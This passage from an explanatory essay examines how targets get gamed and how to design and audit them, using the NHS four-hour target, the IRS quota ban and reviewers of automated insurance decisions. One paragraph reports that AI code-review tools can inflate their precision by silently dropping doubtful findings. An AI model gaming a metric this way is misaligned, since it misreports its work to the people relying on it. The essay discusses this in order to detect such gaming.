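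The estimate assumes that the target had no effect on patients who would have left within three hours, and that staff did not choose whom to hurry according to their chances of survival. Patients' ages and ambulance arrivals fit the second assumption, but records of earlier illness suggest that the hurried patients were slightly sicker, which would make the true fall in deaths larger than the estimate. The study also holds staffing and computer systems constant, so it measures the effect of the incentive, not of everything hospitals changed after 2004. The published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same reductions in waiting and deaths.

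Falsified times could have produced the spike without any patient leaving sooner. To check this, Gruber and colleagues looked at the last digits of the recorded times, which should be evenly spread if nobody alters them. They judged that staff had probably misrecorded fewer than 1% of visits. The test would miss a clerk who always subtracted exactly ten minutes from the true time, but false times can't explain why fewer patients died.

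Shorter waits are a more likely cause of the fall in deaths than extra admissions. Deaths fell most in the diagnosis groups where waits fell most, but admissions rose no more in those groups than in others. When wards were full, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about as much as when wards had space. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers call this evidence strongly suggestive but not causal.

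A simpler before-and-after study of 15 English departments, described in Becker's Hospital Review, found less change. Admissions, deaths in the department and return visits within a week were the same in 2006 as in 2003. The study could have missed an effect that other changes in those years offset. It also counted only deaths in the department, while Gruber and colleagues counted all deaths within 30 days.

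### Why a waiting time is closer to its goal than an override

A shorter wait is usually good for the patient even if the hospital shortens it only to avoid a fine. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* summarises a study of more than five million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission took six to eight hours. The study is observational, and hospitals with long waits may have other problems. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, nonetheless considers such evidence a good reason to keep the four-hour target, which NHS England was then planning to abolish.

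A reviewer who overrides a decision just to reach a minimum number of overrides has probably made a mistake, whereas a doctor who discharges a patient at three hours and 55 minutes just to meet a four-hour target has still shortened the patient's wait.

Outsiders can also check waiting times more easily than they can check whether a human reviewed a decision. Patients know roughly how long they waited, so a survey can expose a hospital that records waits as ending before they did, but a claimant who is refused doesn't know whether anyone read her file.

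The safety of a deadline also depends on whether the easiest decision to make in a hurry is a cautious one. A doctor who was still unsure about a patient near the end of the four hours could admit him, which cost money but kept him under observation. A hurried reviewer at an insurer may have a refusal already written, and accepting it is the less cautious choice. A decision deadline for insurers could therefore shorten waits, as the hospital target did, without giving patients the same protection.

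### The ban on enforcement statistics at the US tax authority

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, must follow the opposite policy. Section 1204 of its 1998 reform act bars it from using records of enforcement results, such as the amount of tax an employee has assessed or the number of properties seized, to evaluate employees or set them quotas. Managers can still read an individual case and judge how well the employee handled it. The act also makes fair treatment of taxpayers one of the standards for evaluating staff, and requires supervisors to certify whether anyone has used the forbidden figures.

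The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a separate watchdog, must determine every year whether the IRS has complied, through audits such as *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025). The auditors check samples of appraisals and other staff documents for enforcement figures. Past audits have generally found scattered violations and no return to quotas.

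The ban suits this kind of figure because a property seizure, like an override, can be right or wrong, so a higher number is not in itself an improvement. A similar rule for reviewers would let a supervisor discuss a particular override but not include the override rate in an appraisal.

A clean audit has limits as evidence. Auditors can find a seizure count in a written appraisal, but they are unlikely to learn that a manager praised someone's numbers in conversation. They also check whether managers used the statistics, and staff can treat taxpayers badly even when their manager complies fully. The multitask model also implies that banning the use of these statistics does not by itself make anyone work carefully.

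### Designing a measure before rewarding it

Many organisations will want some target, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, sets out six steps for designing one:

1. Understand the system, including what causes what and whom the measure will affect.
2. Identify the immediate and longer-term goals.
3. Decide which properties matter most, such as low cost, quick feedback, fairness or resistance to manipulation.
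4. List possible measures and what each leaves out.
5. Plan how to use the measure, and imagine that it has failed and ask why.
6. Review it regularly.

An insurer that followed these steps would probably abandon a minimum override rate at the fourth step, because the rate doesn't measure whether the overrides are correct. If it didn't, it should notice at the fifth step that a reviewer can meet the minimum by reversing decisions without reading the files.

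Manheim illustrates the process with examples but does not test it. He warns that a limit on an efficiency measure tends to become a target. When regulators capped the hours that flight crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. The EDPS's suggested maximum workload for reviewers could have the same effect. An employer that set a maximum of 40 cases per shift might come to expect 40 from each reviewer.

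He also warns that a measure meant for diagnosis can end up being used to judge performance. A British reading test for young children began as a way to find those who needed help, but schools and teachers were then judged by its results. Similarly, if managers collect an override rate only to decide where to look, their successors could easily use it to judge reviewers.

Manheim also recommends combining several measures, but only if people can't exploit them all in the same way. Adding a minimum review time to a minimum override rate would do little, since a reviewer can meet both by leaving a file open unread and then reversing the decision.

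### Appeals as a check on speed

A manager who counts closed cases can also report how many of each reviewer's decisions are reversed on appeal. A reviewer who works fast by not reading files is likely to have more decisions overturned. Cigna's medical directors asked for reversal figures but never got them.

The main weakness of counting reversals on appeal is that few people appeal. Suppose one doctor wrongly refuses 100 requests a month and another wrongly refuses 200. If 5% of these patients appeal and all of them win, the doctors will average five and ten reversals a month. In about one month in eight, the more careful doctor will by chance have at least as many reversals as her colleague. Over a year the averages are 60 and 120, which is a clear difference, but by then many more patients will have been wrongly refused.

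Appeals also reveal hardly any wrong approvals, because people who get what they asked for have no reason to appeal. A doctor who wants fewer reversals can approve every doubtful request. An insurer can lower the figure by making appeals harder, or by giving in before an appeal formally begins. Staff may discourage appeals, especially if their managers complain about appeals, as naviHealth's supervisors did to Amber Lynch. To limit these problems, an independent checker could reread a random sample of approvals and unappealed refusals.

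### Scoring precision instead of rate

Override precision, the share of overrides that are correct, removes the reward for random reversals. But a reviewer can raise it by overriding only when she is certain:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Precision | System's errors corrected | Errors at the end | Net score (2c − n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 60% | 30 of 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Sparing but accurate | 10 | 100% | 10 of 40 | 30 | 10 |
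| Corrects one obvious error | 1 | 100% | 1 of 40 | 39 | 1 |

A reviewer who corrects only one obvious error has perfect precision but has hardly helped. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, makes the same point about AI tools that review computer code. A tool can raise its precision by discarding doubtful findings, and the report won't show how many of those were real. Kwon therefore wants reports to include what the tool dropped. The paper's experiment covered only eight cases and found no statistically significant differences between the tools, but the argument, which Kwon traces back to work from 1970, doesn't depend on the experiment.

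For a reviewer, this means also estimating the share of the system's errors that she corrects. Somebody has to reread some of the decisions she accepted, which takes more work than checking only her overrides. The net score avoids that extra work and still credits the careful reviewer for the corrections that lower her precision.

Both scores depend on the checker. Kwon tested the scoring system by mixing 12 made-up findings in with real ones. The system rejected all 12 and accepted 11 of 12 real findings. An employer could test its checkers the same way, by including a few overrides known to be wrong. This would expose a checker who approves colleagues' overrides out of friendship or because it is quicker.

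### Random selection and planted errors

If an independent person selects the cases for a second check, reviewers can't steer the checker towards easy files. In 2002, English health auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors in at least one waiting-time indicator at 19 of them, with evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier inquiry found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, and five of those cases came to light only under pressure from outsiders.

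Managers can still interfere with a random sample. They might classify disputed claims as "pending" to keep them out of the sample, or let staff tidy a file after learning that it has been chosen. The auditor should therefore draw from a full list of cases, including unfinished ones, and use a copy of each file as it stood when the reviewer closed it.

Random checks are also inefficient when errors are rare. In the earlier example, a random check of 50 cases could easily fail to distinguish the careful reviewer from the one who reverses decisions at random. The employer could instead plant 20 wrong decisions among each reviewer's cases. If the reviewers catch planted errors as often as real ones, the careful reviewer will find about 15 and the other will find about one. The employer also already knows that the planted decisions are wrong.

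Someone who overrides everything would catch all 20, so the employer also has to count how many correct decisions each reviewer reverses. The EDPS also suggests such tests, but there seems to be no published trial of them among people who review claims or benefits. A clerk may recognise a planted file because the surgeon's telephone number doesn't work, or because a colleague had the same file last week. Old cases that were later found to contain an error would be harder to recognise, if the employer changes the names and keeps adding new cases. The results will still be misleading if the system has started making a kind of error that none of the old cases contains.

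### Changing or withholding the formula

People find it harder to game a formula they don't know. Bevan and Hood suggest that governments publish in general terms beforehand how they will assess hospitals, and release the details afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are working or exactly what speed will trigger them.

Manheim describes several versions of this idea, in which an employer keeps the measure secret, chooses part of it after the work is finished, or picks the weights at random. Suppose a reviewer could earn a £200 bonus by spending four hours on pointless overrides. If the employer instead draws one of four measures at random at the end of the quarter and pays the bonus on that one alone, the same four hours are worth £50 on average. But the expected reward for honest work on any single measure falls in the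 same proportion, so Manheim warns that randomness can reduce motivation as well as gaming.

Secrecy also becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded, and sometimes it makes little difference from the start. Cigna's doctors, for example, could see handle times on their dashboard and didn't need to know a formula to understand that the company wanted them to work quickly.

A hidden formula can also seem unfair, and a manager can adjust it afterwards to favour a friend. An employer could reduce both problems by telling staff the full list of possible measures, having an outsider draw from it at random and publishing the result. This protects less against gaming than complete secrecy does, but it lets a reviewer facing dismissal challenge the calculation.

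### Who does the measuring

English hospitals supplied much of the data for their own star ratings. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic checking an "audit hole" and recommend a separate body to audit performance data. They add that overseers may not want to check, since ministers also benefit from good figures. Soviet officials who supervised factories answered for the same production targets as the factories, and often tolerated or encouraged gaming.

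Moving the count to the compliance department therefore only partly solves the problem if the department's head reports to the executive whose bonus depends on the result. The separation between TIGTA and the IRS is stronger. An outside firm may be less independent than it looks if the company it checks can decline to renew its contract. Some firms have the opposite incentive, because they sell reviews and gain from finding many errors.

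### Protecting reviewers who disagree

Reviewers often know that a system or a target is failing before the figures show it. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip from a member of staff on almost every visit. They think a visit might also have uncovered the high death rate among children after heart surgery at a Bristol hospital in the 1990s, because staff there were distressed by it. This is a good reason for auditors to talk to reviewers in private as well as read their files. In peer learning, radiology departments offer a related protection by promising not to use the discussions to judge individuals.

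*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposed in 2026 promising reviewers that overriding won't harm their careers. That promise means little if every override makes a reviewer miss her throughput target. In the earlier example, an override takes 21 minutes and a confirmation takes six, so the employer could count each override as three and a half confirmations. Correcting a real mistake would then not put a reviewer behind on her target.

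A careless reviewer could game that credit by reversing a decision in one minute and collecting credit for 21. The employer could give the credit only for overrides with a specific reason and have an independent checker read a random sample of them. The checker should judge whether the reason was sensible given the file. If the credit depended on the override turning out to be right, a reviewer with a reasonable doubt would still risk losing 15 minutes by acting on it.
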